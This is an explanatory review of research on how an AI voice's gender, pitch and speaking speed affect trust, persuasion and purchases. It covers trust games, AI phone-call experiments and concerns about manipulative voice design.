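*Don't panic, it's a robot* (Sánchez Medero and Losada Maestre, 2025) gave a self-driving ambulance a male or female voice with a dominant or friendly personality. The male voice inspired more confidence than the female one when both were dominant, but there was no gender difference when both were friendly. The gap between the dominant voices could mean either that people rewarded a man for sounding dominant or that they penalised a woman for it. The first explanation would contradict the asymmetry, because people would be judging male voices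 by context too, while the second is what the asymmetry implies.

A clearer counterexample comes from *Do Men Have No Need for "Feminist" Artificial Intelligence?*, in which both men and women rated a finance coach most favourably when it had a female voice, although finance is stereotypically masculine. Men's preference also goes against the idea that people favour voices of their own gender. Men favoured a coach with little agency, meaning one that was less assertive and independent, while women leaned towards a more agentic one. Men may accept a female voice in a masculine field more readily if it behaves in a stereotypically feminine way. However, the ratings measured how well the coach satisfied people's psychological needs, not how far they trusted it.

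Lee and Sun's *Testing a theoretical model of trust in human-machine communication*, however, found no sign that the task changes the effect of gender. In the study, 229 people asked an American male or female Siri functional or social questions. Neither voice did better on one kind of question than on the other. Role congruity predicts a difference if people associate practical information with men and socialising with women.

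The evidence closest to actual reliance also counts against role congruity. *Humans vs. AI or Women vs. AI?* (2026) reports two experiments on how much people let a partner influence their decisions. In the first, participants accepted less influence from women than from men, but as much from female AI partners as from male ones. The second tested AI partners on two types of task and found no gender difference on either. It is unclear from the abstract whether the partners spoke, and a voice might have had more effect. But the first experiment did detect a bias against human women, which makes it harder to argue that the method was too insensitive to detect one against female AI.

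## How do pitch and speaking speed change how trustworthy a voice sounds?

Designers can change the pitch and speed of either a male or a female voice, but neither change has a consistent effect on trust. People deciding whom to trust with money mostly favour higher voices, but when they only rate how trustworthy a voice sounds, some results favour higher voices and others lower ones. Faster speakers usually get better ratings, but slower speakers received more money in one research group's investment games.

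### Adding up the pitch studies

The systematic review by Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues covers 14 studies of human speakers and 10 of machine voices, some of which were really recordings of people. Twenty-one of the 24 studies looked at pitch. Counting the results that the review lists for them gives no clear winner:

| | Higher pitch raised trust | Higher pitch lowered trust | No significant effect | Depended on the words |
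|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speakers | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Machine voices | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 8 | 5 | 7 | 1 |

Higher pitch seems to increase trust more in machines than in people, but much of this advantage disappears without the three machine studies that didn't test how high the machine's voice was. Two of them, one counted in favour of higher pitch and one against, measured the pitch of the listener's own voice. People may speak differently to a machine they trust, but a designer can't infer from that how the machine should sound. The third, counted in favour of higher pitch, varied how widely the voice's pitch moved rather than how high it was.

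In the four remaining positive results, pitch varied along with other features of the voice. One study compared an "urgent" voice with a "calm" one that was lower, slower and flatter. Another compared an extraverted voice with an introverted one that was lower, slower and quieter. A third compared amused with neutral speech, and the fourth compared the voices of twelve different women. Tolmeijer's study of flight bookings and financial surveys and Goodman and Mayhorn's first study of medication advice both raised and lowered the pitch of synthetic voices independently of other features. Neither found a significant effect of pitch on trust. The case for giving assistants a higher voice is therefore weaker than the number of positive results suggests, although Goodman and Mayhorn had only 47 participants and could easily have missed a modest effect.

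The results of studies on human speakers conflict more clearly. Maltezou-Papastylianou's team argue that these results make more sense when sorted by situation. In two studies of public speaking, where authority may matter, listeners trusted lower voices more. When they heard short greetings in English, listeners tended to put more trust in voices that were higher or had a rising melody.

A speaker's words can also change how pitch affects trust. Jillian O'Connor and Pat Barclay played women the voices of four men, with the pitch raised or lowered. The women trusted the lower voices less, particularly when the men said antisocial words such as "fraud" or "cheat", according to the University of Guelph's *Women View Lower Voices as Less Trustworthy, U of G Study Finds* (2018). The review describes a complete reversal, with lower voices trusted more when the words were friendly. In both accounts,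 the women trusted lower voices less when the words were antisocial, which fits the frequency code's link between low pitch and aggression.

Context is a plausible explanation, but sorting the studies afterwards is a weak way to test it. The reviewers divided 24 studies into seven situations, one of which contains a single study, and with so few in each group, a chance pattern can easily look meaningful. The studies also differ in language, speakers and method. The reviewers suggest that English listeners prefer higher pitch when they rate voices one at a time and lower pitch when they choose between two. But studies in which listeners choose between two voices have also had mixed results. Schild, Stern and Zettler, in *Linking men's voice pitch to actual and perceived trustworthiness across domains*, list five studies in which listeners compared altered male voices for general trustworthiness.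 Listeners trusted lower pitch more in two of them and higher pitch more in one, and the other two found no effect.

In 2017, O'Connor and Barclay ran a better test by keeping the method the same and changing only the question, asking about trust in general, in money matters and in romantic relationships. For money, listeners favoured higher pitch in both men and women, but for trust in general that preference did not hold for both sexes. The pitch people prefer can therefore depend on what they are trusting the speaker to do.

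### Competence and warmth

The same change in pitch can make a speaker sound more capable and less kind. For *Voice-based assessments of trustworthiness, competence, and warmth in blind and sighted adults*, Oleszkiewicz, Pisanski and colleagues (2016) recorded four men and four women saying five vowels. They then used software to make a higher and a lower version of each voice. The women's voices averaged 251 hertz when raised and 190 when lowered, and the men's averaged 137 and 82. Because listeners heard the same people at both pitches, differences between speakers can't explain the results.

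Fifty Polish adults, 27 of them blind, took part. Each heard either the men or the women and rated every voice for competence, warmth and trustworthiness on a 7-point scale. These are the average ratings for blind and sighted listeners combined:

| | Women, raised | Women, lowered | Men, raised | Men, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.46 | 4.46 | 3.55 | 4.12 |
| Warmth | 4.37 | 3.94 | 4.06 | 3.95 |
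| Trustworthiness | 3.71 | 4.36 | 3.56 | 4.15 |

Lowering the pitch of a woman's voice made her sound more trustworthy and one point more competent, but 0.43 points less warm. Men also sounded more competent and trustworthy at the lower pitch, but about as warm as before.

If trust is a weighted average of perceived competence and warmth, lowering a woman's voice could raise or lower trust, depending on the weights. The change raises competence by 1.00 points and reduces warmth by 0.43, so trust rises by about 0.3 points if the listener cares equally about both, and falls by about 0.3 points if competence counts for only 10%. The two effects cancel out when competence counts for about 30%. The actual increase in trustworthiness, 0.65 points, fits a competence weight of about three quarters.

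Whether listeners give more weight to signs of goodwill or of accuracy in a voice probably depends on which the task requires. A lower voice could therefore help an assistant that gives directions but harm one that asks for a favour.

People may also weigh warmth and competence differently when nobody mentions a task. Oleszkiewicz's team describe a study of Scottish speakers saying "hello" in which ratings of trustworthiness and warmth rose together, and both were higher for voices rated less competent. According to the 2025 review, men with higher-pitched voices also sounded more trustworthy in that study. The Polish result for men's voices was the opposite, but both results match the model's predictions if the Polish listeners took "trustworthy" to mean something like "capable" and the listeners in the Scottish study took it to mean "kind".

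This explanation is still partly a guess, because neither study asked listeners what they meant by "trustworthy". The Polish experiment was also small, with 28 people rating the women and 21 rating the men, and listeners heard only vowels, so there were no statements to trust or doubt. Lowering a woman's voice raised her trustworthiness rating by 1.06 points among sighted listeners but only 0.30 among blind ones. Oleszkiewicz and her co-authors suggest that blind people, who often depend on others' help, may be more cautious about judging from the voice alone.

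### Whom to trust with money

In trust games, a partner's goodwill matters more than their skill, so the model predicts an advantage for higher voices. O'Connor found this advantage in a later study, which Dolan (2025) describes in *Voice pitch influences who we trust with money*. In that study, 118 students heard 48 male and female voices saying vowels or "hello". Software had made each voice slightly higher or lower.

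O'Connor suspected that earlier results conflicted because some tasks were riskier than others, and tested this with two games. In the less risky game, the speaker could split a sum equally or unequally. The riskier one worked like an investment game. In both games, students chose partners with higher-pitched voices more often and sent them more, so the level of risk does not seem to explain the conflict.

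The students also expected lower-pitched speakers to take more financial risks, such as gambling or buying shares. That expectation may be another reason not to give them money, besides any lack of warmth.

More surprisingly, students were also more generous to higher-pitched speakers when they had nothing to gain. In one part of the study, they imagined that a speaker had sent them money and decided how much to return, though they could keep it all without penalty. Pitch therefore affected more than their predictions of how the speaker would behave. They may have liked these speakers more or felt that they deserved better treatment. If so, the amount sent in an investment game may reflect kindness as well as trust.

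O'Connor's games didn't use real money, and most of the students were young women. But Montano, Tigue and colleagues (2017) found a similar preference in *Men's voice pitch influences women's trusting behavior*. In their game, women could take a small sum and end the game, or trust a man to divide a larger sum. They trusted men more when software had raised the pitch of the men's voices.

However, the cheerful voice in Knight's investment game was more than five semitones higher than the neutral one, and players who heard it invested no more money. Cheerful and neutral voices differ in other ways besides pitch, and each player heard only one voice, whereas O'Connor's students heard many in quick succession. Pitch may matter more when people can compare voices than when they hear only one, as most users of an assistant do.

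Little evidence suggests that preferring higher voices helps people choose better partners. O'Connor says no evidence links the sound of people's voices to how they behave with money. Torre and colleagues even cite an experiment in which men with naturally lower voices contributed more to a shared pot. The pitch of a synthetic voice is only a setting, so listeners can't use it to judge whether an assistant is trustworthy.

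### Fast talkers

In an early study from 1976, the psychologist Norman Miller and colleagues reported that people found fast speakers more credible and persuasive. Three years later, William Apple, Lynn Streeter and Robert Krauss found that listeners considered men less truthful when they spoke slowly or had high voices.

This explanation soon proved too simple. Miller's team had asked speakers to talk faster or slower, and people who do this may also change their pitch, loudness or clarity. *Talking fast and changing attitudes*, a critique of this early work, controlled for several such problems and did not find that speed straightforwardly increased credibility. In *Speed of speech and persuasion* (Smith and Shaffer, 1995), speaking at 220 words a minute instead of 180 made a speaker more persuasive by making them seem more credible, but only when the topic was moderately, not highly, relevant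 to listeners.

Later studies of trust mostly agree with the early ones. Of the eight in the 2025 review that examined speed, five found more trust in faster speech, two found no effect and one leaned towards slower speech. As with pitch, the evidence is weaker than this count suggests. Two of the five positive results come from the urgent and extraverted voices, which were also higher in pitch. A third comes from an investment game in which the finding later reversed. The other two are a Japanese experiment with one speaker and a Singapore study with many more.

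For the Singapore study, *Angry, old, male*, Schirmer, Chiu and colleagues (2020) recorded 20 speakers with acting experience, half young and half older, with equal numbers of men and women. Each speaker said two sentences, such as "The politician faced his audience", in 13 tones of voice, including happy, afraid, doubtful and trustworthy. Eighty listeners then rated all 520 recordings for trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7.

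Because every speaker said the same sentences, a shorter recording meant faster speech, counting any pauses. The researchers calculated how much various differences changed the odds of a higher trust rating. For speed, emotion and pitch, they used a difference of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the recordings typically varied:

| Difference | Odds of a higher trust rating |
|---|---|
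| Faster speech, by one standard deviation | 2.1 times |
| More positive emotion, by one standard deviation (younger listeners only) | 1.9 times |
| Younger rather than older speaker | 1.8 times |
| Female rather than male speaker | 1.4 times |
| Lower pitch, by one standard deviation | 1.3 times |

For example, if a recording had a 50% chance of scoring 5 or more, one that was faster by one standard deviation would have about a 67% chance. Schirmer's team concluded that fast speech mattered more than the speaker's emotion, age or sex. This ranking is only rough, because an increase in speed is hard to compare with the difference between a young and an old speaker.

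Speed was also related to other differences in the table, since younger speakers talked faster and happier-sounding recordings tended to be shorter. Schirmer and colleagues analysed the sound measures one at a time, so the figure for speed includes some of the effect of sounding young or positive. Speed is a good predictor of trust ratings, but speeding up a recording may not raise them by as much as the figure suggests.

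The result for pitch was even weaker. It was significant for only one of the two sentences, and it appeared only after the researchers removed small errors from their pitch measurements. They had also retracted an earlier version of the study because it measured pitch and loudness over whole sentences, including sounds that have no pitch, such as voiceless consonants. That mistake did not affect the recording lengths used for the speed result.

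Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann (2025), in *Evaluating trustworthiness across ethnically diverse human and commercial synthesised voices*, asked 180 people in Britain to rate six human and six commercial synthetic speakers. Each speaker said three seven-syllable sentences, such as "Hi, the shops are still open". The human speakers said them first in their natural tone and then while trying to sound trustworthy.

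When the six speakers tried to sound trustworthy without being told how, all of them raised their pitch and five spoke faster. This seems to have worked, since their ratings rose by about one point out of 7. Across the human and synthetic recordings together, listeners also gave higher ratings to faster and higher-pitched speech.

The effect of speed was modest. A recording one second shorter scored about 0.6 points higher, but most recordings lasted only about a second and a half, so cutting a fifth of a second from one would add about 0.1 points.

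Both results could also reflect who the speakers were. Women's voices are higher than men's, and the analysis of sound features did not account for the speaker's sex, so some of the pitch effect may be a preference for the women. The speed result may depend heavily on one man. His natural recordings averaged 2.7 seconds, while no other speaker's averaged more than 2, but he took only 1.5 seconds when he tried to sound trustworthy. Repeating the analysis without him would show how much he affected the result.

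### One slow speaker and a reversed result

Torre's team ran this kind of check on their investment game, and it changed their conclusions. Their 83 players had partners voiced by twelve women with four British accents. In the first analysis, players sent more money to women with higher voices. But one of the three Birmingham speakers had both the lowest pitch and by far the slowest articulation rate of the twelve. When the researchers left her out, the pitch effect disappeared, and players sent more money to slower speakers.

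To see how one person can do this, imagine a graph with a dot for each woman, showing her pitch along the bottom and the money she received up the side. Suppose eleven of the dots form a cloud with no slope. A twelfth woman with a much lower pitch and slightly less money will tilt the best-fit line upward, so that higher voices appear to earn more. A graph of speed would tilt the same way, because she also spoke much more slowly than the others. She could even hide a slight downward slope among the other eleven, so that faster speech appears to help when it does not.

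The 2025 review's evidence for faster speech includes an earlier analysis of this game, Torre, White and Goslin's *Behavioural mediation of prosodic cues to implicit judgements of trustworthiness* (2016), which used the same data as the 2023 article. Both papers describe 83 players, twelve women with the same four accents, and sentences averaging 16.95 syllables, and the average sums sent to each accent match almost to the penny. Ilaria Torre's doctoral thesis, *The impact of voice on trust attributions* (2017), contains a third analysis.

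The table shows how the results changed. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this strong if no real effect existed. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05.

| Analysis | Women included | Higher pitch | Faster speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 paper | 12 | More money (p = .015) | More money, not significant (p = .063) |
| 2017 thesis | 11 | More money, not significant (p = .072) | Less money (p = .033) |
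| 2023 article | 12 | More money (p < .05) | No effect found |
| 2023 article | 11 | No effect found | Less money (p < .05) |

The review's entry for faster speech rests on a result that narrowly missed significance and then reversed when the researchers removed one speaker, so it should not count as independent evidence that faster speech sounds more trustworthy.

Torre and colleagues suggest that trust follows an upside-down U, rising as speech slows to a careful pace and falling when it becomes very slow. This is plausible, but only one woman in the game spoke very slowly, and players may have disliked her low pitch, her slowness or something else about her. Leaving her out raised the average sum sent to Birmingham speakers from £4.14 to just £4.17, so players sent her only slightly less than they sent the others.

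The preference for slower speech among the other eleven is uncertain too. The players made more than 6,000 decisions, but they heard only eleven or twelve voices. The analysis allowed for differences between players but not for other differences between speakers. If two of the slower women also happened to sound friendly, the effect of their friendliness could have looked like an effect of speed. The p-values therefore overstate the strength of the evidence about pitch and speed.

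### Changing pitch and speed separately

Torre had already avoided much of this problem in another investment game in the thesis. Software altered the voices of one man and one woman so that each could be high or low and fast or slow. The high and low versions were about five semitones apart, and the fast versions were 11 to 14% faster than the slow ones. The 120 players, 100 of them women, each played against both speakers.

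Players sent more money to partners with higher voices and, to a lesser extent, to those with slower ones. The higher voices had an advantage from the first round, before players knew anything about how their partner would behave. Slow speech helped only in the second half of the game, and only for the higher voices, so its effect, unlike that of pitch, doesn't seem to come from a first impression.

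This experiment is better evidence than the comparison of twelve women, because the same person spoke in every version. It supports O'Connor's finding that higher voices attract more money, and it makes the preference for slower speech more credible. But it used only two speakers, and the software changed pitch much more than speed, so it can't show whether pitch or speed matters more in general.

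Slow speech earned more money in these games even though fast speech usually gets higher ratings, which is harder to explain. Both readings of the effort code may be right. Fast speech may suggest competence and slow speech cooperation, and cooperation would matter more in these games. Torre's thesis offers another possibility, that players focus on avoiding losses and people in that frame of mind respond better to a cautious manner. No study has directly tested either explanation. A direct test would need the same people to rate fast and slow versions of a voice and then play against them.

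The studies may also have tested different ranges of speed. Torre cites earlier experiments in which listeners reacted badly to both very slow and very fast speech. *Vocal speed and processing of persuasive messages*, which reports six studies with 3,958 participants in total, also found that the effects of speed follow a curve. If trust follows such a curve, speeding up a slow voice could increase it, while speeding up a fast one could reduce it.

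José Benki and colleagues found a similar pattern among telephone interviewers, Christie Nicholson reports in Scientific American. Interviewers who spoke at about three and a half words per second persuaded more people to take a survey than slower or faster ones did, and varying their pitch made no difference. That pace is about 210 words a minute, close to the 220 that Smith and Shaffer used as their fast condition.

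## Does an AI's voice change what people believe or buy?

On average, an AI's voice seems to have a small effect on what people believe or buy. Two large projects used live phone calls, one about politics and the other with customers, and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between male and female AI voices. Two smaller studies of shopping report bigger effects, but one found them mainly in people's opinions of the voice, and the other changed some of the wording along with the voice.

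Political campaigns have often acted as if men persuade better than women. *Male voice-overs dominate political ads* (2016) describes a study of about 7,000 ads from the 2010–12 US congressional elections. About 63% had a male narrator, 28% a female one, and the rest both. These choices show what campaigns expected to work, but their expectations may have been wrong.

### 4,300 political phone calls

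The effect of a voice's gender on persuasion is hard to test with human speakers, because men and women may phrase their arguments differently as well as sound different. If a man persuades more people than a woman does, his listeners could be reacting to his voice or his words. Dolan (2026) explains in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* that even trained actors struggle to keep gendered habits of speech constant in a live conversation.

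*Perceived gender and political persuasion* reports an earlier experiment that tackled the problem in writing. People discussed the 2020 Democratic primaries on an anonymous chat platform, where some had an avatar of the wrong gender. When men and women talked to each other under their own gender, the men had more influence. Women did not gain influence by appearing to be men, and may even have lost some, which suggests that stereotypes alone don't explain the difference. The researchers suspect that people lose influence when their way of writing doesn't fit the gender they appear to have. If so, relabelling real people's words creates a new problem for experiments like this one.

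An AI caller avoids this, because one program can supply the words for every voice. Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University (BYU), and colleagues there and at Purdue University used this method in an experiment published in the journal PNAS in 2026. They recruited about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025. Participants were first asked about government spending on defence and on aid to the poor. For each, they said whether the spending does more harm or good, whether it should rise or fall, and whether it makes democracy stronger. The researchers combined the three answers on each topic into one attitude score.

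They then randomly assigned each person one of the two topics and a male or female caller, balancing the groups by gender and political party. A Russian newspaper article, Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), describes the calls. Software turned the participant's speech into text, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a reply, and a speech synthesiser read it out in one of 14 voices with various accents. In two or three minutes, the AI asked for the person's opinion and argued for the opposite. Afterwards, the researchers measured people's attitudes again.

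GPT-4o had the same prompt whichever voice read out its words, but the conversations differed because the model responded to what each person said. For example, if people interrupted female voices more often, the AI would have had less time to make its case in those calls. Because each person was randomly assigned a voice, a consistent difference of this kind would itself be an effect of the voice. Using 14 voices also made the result less dependent on the peculiarities of individual voices than in Goodman's medical experiment, which had the weakness of using only one man and one woman.

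On average, the calls moved people towards the AI's position, and the size of the shift did not differ significantly between male and female voices. If half the participants heard a male voice and half a female one, an experiment of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09 standard deviations, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. A large gap is therefore very unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a gap of one point.

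*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that GPT-4o was 2.94 percentage points more persuasive when British adults discussed politics with it in text than when they read a single message from it. That is a 41% increase, which implies a total shift of about 10 points from conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so this is only a rough guide to the effect of a short phone call. Still, having a conversation with an AI seems to affect people's views much more than whether it sounds like a man or a woman.

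Participants in Busby's experiment changed their minds more about defence than about aid to the poor. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the topic itself probably caused this, but with only two topics, we can't tell why. It may be because defence is stereotypically masculine, or because people had weaker opinions about it. Women changed their minds more than men did, though men and women differ in many ways that could explain this.

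Dolan reports that gender gaps in political influence may depend less on how women sound than on the issue and the audience. That conclusion is better supported for AI callers than for human politicians, because participants knew in advance that they would talk to an AI, although the caller did not say so during the call. Listeners may hold a female voice against a speaker only when she is human, which would fit the results of *Humans vs. AI or Women vs. AI?*.

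### The penalty for unexpected opinions

An earlier account of the phone experiment reported a clearer gender bias. According to the abstract in BYU's *The Sound of Persuasion*, female voices suffered "important penalties" when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes, while male voices did not. A conference abstract by Preece, *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI*, made the same claim, and both abstracts presented the result as support for role congruity theory.

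The penalty is much less prominent in the published paper, where the main finding is now that the caller's gender made no meaningful difference. Век reports that female voices were in some cases slightly less persuasive when they argued for positions that people traditionally associate with men, but this result comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs further testing.

This more cautious version is easier to defend. Each topic had two sides, making four positions in total. If the groups were equal, only about 540 people heard each position from each gender of voice. With groups that size, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.17 standard deviations or more, twice the minimum for the full sample. Testing the four positions separately also creates about a 19% chance that at least one comparison will look significant even if no real penalty exists.

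A small penalty is still plausible, because Videira and DeAndrea also found that people judged feminine assistants, but not masculine ones, by whether they suited the task. A new experiment could settle this if researchers named the relevant positions in advance. It would need about 4,300 more people to detect a difference of 0.09 standard deviations on just one position.

### Selling by phone

In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025, revised May 2026) report five randomised field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls to customers. They found no evidence of a single best voice. How old the voice sounded made no overall difference, and its gender mattered only in combination with its emotional tone. Gentle and stern tones both worked better than a flirtatious one.

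A voice's gender can affect sales only in combination with its tone. Suppose a gentle female voice and a stern male voice each persuade 6% of customers to buy, while a stern female voice and a gentle male voice each persuade 4%. Male and female voices both average 5%, and so do gentle and stern ones. But a company that uses either of the first two voices makes 50% more sales than one that uses either of the others.

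The real differences could be much smaller. The paper's abstract doesn't specify what counted as persuading a customer, which combinations did best or how large any effect was. Each experiment had almost 25,000 calls on average, so even a minor difference can be statistically significant. If 5% of customers normally say yes, an experiment of that size comparing two voices could reliably detect an increase to about 5.8%. Finding no overall gender effect is therefore good evidence that any such effect is small, but the statistically significant effects may also be small.

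Calls that made direct statements also did better than calls that asked ordinary or rhetorical questions. This isn't a voice bias, because wording changes what the AI says, although Jia and colleagues count it as a feature of the voice.

The effects also varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the type of city and whether the call came on a weekday or a weekend. Some of this variation may be real, since people shop for different things in different circumstances. But dividing customers in so many ways will also produce patterns by chance, so a company would need to check them on new customers before relying on them.

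### Sounding convincing

Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, asked 335 people to imagine shopping with an assistant that read out product reviews. Each person heard one type of synthetic voice, which was male or female, younger or middle-aged, and positive, neutral or negative in tone. The researchers changed how old the voices sounded by adjusting pitch and speed. Participants marked how likely they were to buy each product and later rated how compelling and convincing the voice was.

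The middle-aged female voices scored 0.67 points lower for persuasiveness than the middle-aged male voices and 0.63 points lower than the younger female voices. Both differences are about 0.4 standard deviations, more than four times the smallest difference Busby's experiment could reliably detect. Both comparisons involve the middle-aged female voices, so it may be more accurate to say that those voices did badly than to conclude, as Pias and colleagues do, that middle-aged men and younger women sound most persuasive.

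Goodman's medical experiment found the opposite pattern, in which the younger male and older female voices did better, so no general rule about age and gender can explain both results. At least part of the difference must come from the task, the particular voices or chance.

The age and gender of the voice had no significant direct effect on whether people followed the assistant's recommendation. They had an indirect effect, because people found some voices more persuasive and were more likely to follow advice from a voice they found persuasive. This is weak evidence that the voice would change sales. Participants spent no money, and they rated the voice after considering the products, so they may have called it convincing because the reviews had already convinced them.

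Bad reviews were less persuasive in a sad or frustrated voice than in a neutral one. Cheerful and neutral voices worked about equally well for good reviews. Some participants found the enthusiasm sincere, but one thought the voice sounded as if "it's selling something". A company might therefore gain little by making a neutral voice more cheerful.

### An authoritative voice and the wrong answer

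The most dramatic results come from *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested synthetic female voices in Mandarin. The researchers treated the voices as possible "dark patterns", designs that trick people into serving a company's interests. Thirty-six Chinese adults, with an average age of 22.6, used a website to shop and look for answers to questions, and heard voices designed to sound neutral, authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or uncertain.

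In one task, the researchers tried to make people choose a particular option. When the task was to answer a question, that option was false. The table shows how often participants chose it:

| Voice and task | With a neutral voice | With the altered voice |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative, shopping | 2.9% | 35.3% |
| Authoritative, questions | 22.7% | 77.3% |
| Emotional, questions | 27.2% | 81.8% |
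| Friendly, questions | 34.8% | 55.9% |

An exaggerated version of the authoritative voice raised the shopping figure further, to 61.7%. The paper describes this as an increase of 2,027.6%, which is so large mainly because the starting figure was so low. The percentages match 1 choice out of 34 with the neutral voice, 12 with the authoritative voice and 21 with the exaggerated one. If one more person had chosen the product with the neutral voice, the increase would have been about 950%.

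An increase from 1 choice to 21 is still hard to explain by chance. But the voice may not have been the only cause, because the researchers also adjusted some of the text to suit each voice. Although they describe these changes as minimal, a phrase that makes a voice sound more authoritative could also make the option sound better. If only the targeted option had the unusual voice, it may also have attracted attention by standing out.

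Pitch and pace don't explain the results well either. The researchers planned a low, slow authoritative voice, a higher friendly voice and a fast urgent one. Their measurements of the finished audio were rather different. Pace here is the number of sound onsets per second, a rough measure of syllables:

| Voice | Average pitch (hertz) | Pace (onsets per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 248 | 4.6 |
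| Authoritative | 238 | 4.0 |
| Authoritative, exaggerated | 222 | 3.9 |
| Friendly | 225 | 3.9 |
| Emotional | 323 | 4.0 |
| Urgent | 246 | 4.4 |
| Urgent, exaggerated | 295 | 4.2 |

The friendly voice and the exaggerated authoritative voice had almost the same pitch and pace, but people answering questions chose the false option 55.9% of the time with the friendly voice and 76.4% with the authoritative one. Something else must have made the difference, such as voice quality, intonation or the text. The "fast" urgent voice was slower than the neutral one, so this experiment can't test the early claim that fast talkers are more persuasive.

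Some voices made people less trusting or less willing to buy. In another task, participants rated their trust in false information on a 7-point scale. An urgent voice lowered average trust from 4.78 to 3.85, and a friendly one lowered it from 4.91 to 4.42, while an emotional voice raised it slightly, from 4.97 to 5.20. Several participants thought the friendly voice sounded too casual or too much like a sales pitch. In shopping, moderate urgency raised intention to buy from 3.50 to 3.74, but exaggerated urgency reduced it to 3.24.

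Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that no participants became suspicious during the tasks, though they identified the type of voice correctly 76% of the time when asked afterwards. People can evidently notice that a voice sounds authoritative or emotional without suspecting that someone chose it to influence them.

### Changing a diagnosis

In an experiment on self-diagnosis, the AI's voice had no detectable effect on people's decisions. For *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people eight short descriptions of patients' symptoms. For each, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence, then heard an AI recommend either the same diagnosis or a different one. They could then change their answer.

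Each person heard a human-like voice for four cases and a machine-like voice for the other four. The human-like voice took audible breaths and sometimes said "ähm", the German equivalent of "um". The machine-like voice was flat, and the researchers had lowered its pitch and slowed it slightly. Apart from the hesitations, both gave the same explanations.

Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 1.2% when it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence by 0.96 points on a 7-point scale, while disagreement lowered it by only 0.09. The average drop was small because people who kept their own diagnosis became less confident, while those who switched were slightly more confident in the AI's answer than they had been in their own.

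Voice made no significant difference to any of this, although participants rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy. The results were precise enough to make a large effect of voice on confidence unlikely. The estimate of its effect on changed diagnoses was less certain, because participants almost never changed their diagnosis when the AI agreed with them.

Listeners rated the two voices as similarly competent, which may explain why the more trustworthy-sounding one had no more influence. For a medical question, listeners probably care more about whether the assistant knows the answer than about how warm it seems. The hesitations may also have made the human-like voice sound less certain, cancelling out some of the benefit of its warmth. Both voices sounded fairly artificial, so a more realistic one might have influenced listeners more.

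This was another imaginary decision, and 85% of the participants were under 35. But the result matches that of Knight's investment game, where higher trust ratings didn't lead to larger investments either.

### Could companies use voices to win unearned trust?

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to avoid that process. An authoritative voice is not a reason to believe a medical claim or buy a kettle. A company that uses one to make poor advice more convincing gains unwarranted trust.

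A talking assistant needs some kind of voice, so choosing a pleasant one is not always manipulation. The clearest abuse is a voice that conveys false information. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* describes a mother who sent a scammer $5,400 after hearing what sounded like her daughter in a panic. She responded sensibly to false evidence about who was speaking. An authoritative synthetic voice is less plainly deceptive, but it may still suggest expertise the assistant lacks.

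The small average effects in the largest studies suggest that a voice alone won't make most people believe or buy something. What an AI says seems to matter more. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, mainly because it could quickly supply more information. When the researchers limited the AI to human speeds and message lengths, coached experts could match it. A company that wants to influence people probably has more to gain from better or more misleading arguments than from a better voice.

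*Persistence of voice pitch bias against policy differences* (Cinar and Kıbrıs, 2023) found that voters were more likely to choose the lower-voiced of two otherwise identical candidates. A voice may matter more when people have no other basis for choosing, as when they compare two similar products.

Even an effect too small for any one customer to notice can be worth a lot to a company. If a different voice persuaded an extra 0.2% of the people it called, a company that made 10 million calls would gain 20,000 sales. The company could find the better voice by testing several on its own customers, without knowing why that voice worked. If the product were poor, the voice would have led 20,000 people to buy something they would otherwise have sensibly refused.

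A voice can also make people less careful without persuading them of anything. According to the University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, people enjoy using assistants with more human-like voices, and that enjoyment makes them see less security risk and less reason to stop. Experiments that measure only sales or opinions would miss this effect.

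Zhang, Chen and colleagues recommend that designers avoid authoritative voices when users need to make an unbiased choice. Pias and colleagues want companies to disclose when an assistant is trying to persuade and to let users customise its voice. Customisation would stop a company from imposing the voice that sells most, but it would not remove the bias, because users may choose a voice that leads them to trust the assistant's advice more than they should.

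### A different voice for each listener

Small average effects are less reassuring if companies can match voices to individual customers. Suppose one voice persuades 6% of men and 4% of women to buy, while another persuades 4% of men and 6% of women. If half of the customers are men, either voice alone persuades 5% of customers. A company that gives men the first voice and women the second persuades 6%, so it makes a fifth more sales.

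Jia and colleagues found variation between customers, which makes this kind of targeting possible in principle. In the Mandarin study, men tended to prefer friendly voices and young female ones, while women tended to prefer authoritative ones. This pattern fitted 25 of the 36 participants. But participants described these preferences in interviews, and the diagnosis experiment suggests that liking a voice more doesn't necessarily mean following its advice more.

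A company could also make an assistant sound like the customer. Nautilus reports that researchers found voices similar to people's own more persuasive, and the University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous* (2026) warns about this use of the technology. AI can now copy a voice from a few seconds of speech, which a company could record during an ordinary call. In Reinkemeier and Gnewuch's bookselling experiment, matching the assistant's gender to the customer's made no significant difference to trust, but a copy of the customer's voice would be a much closer match.

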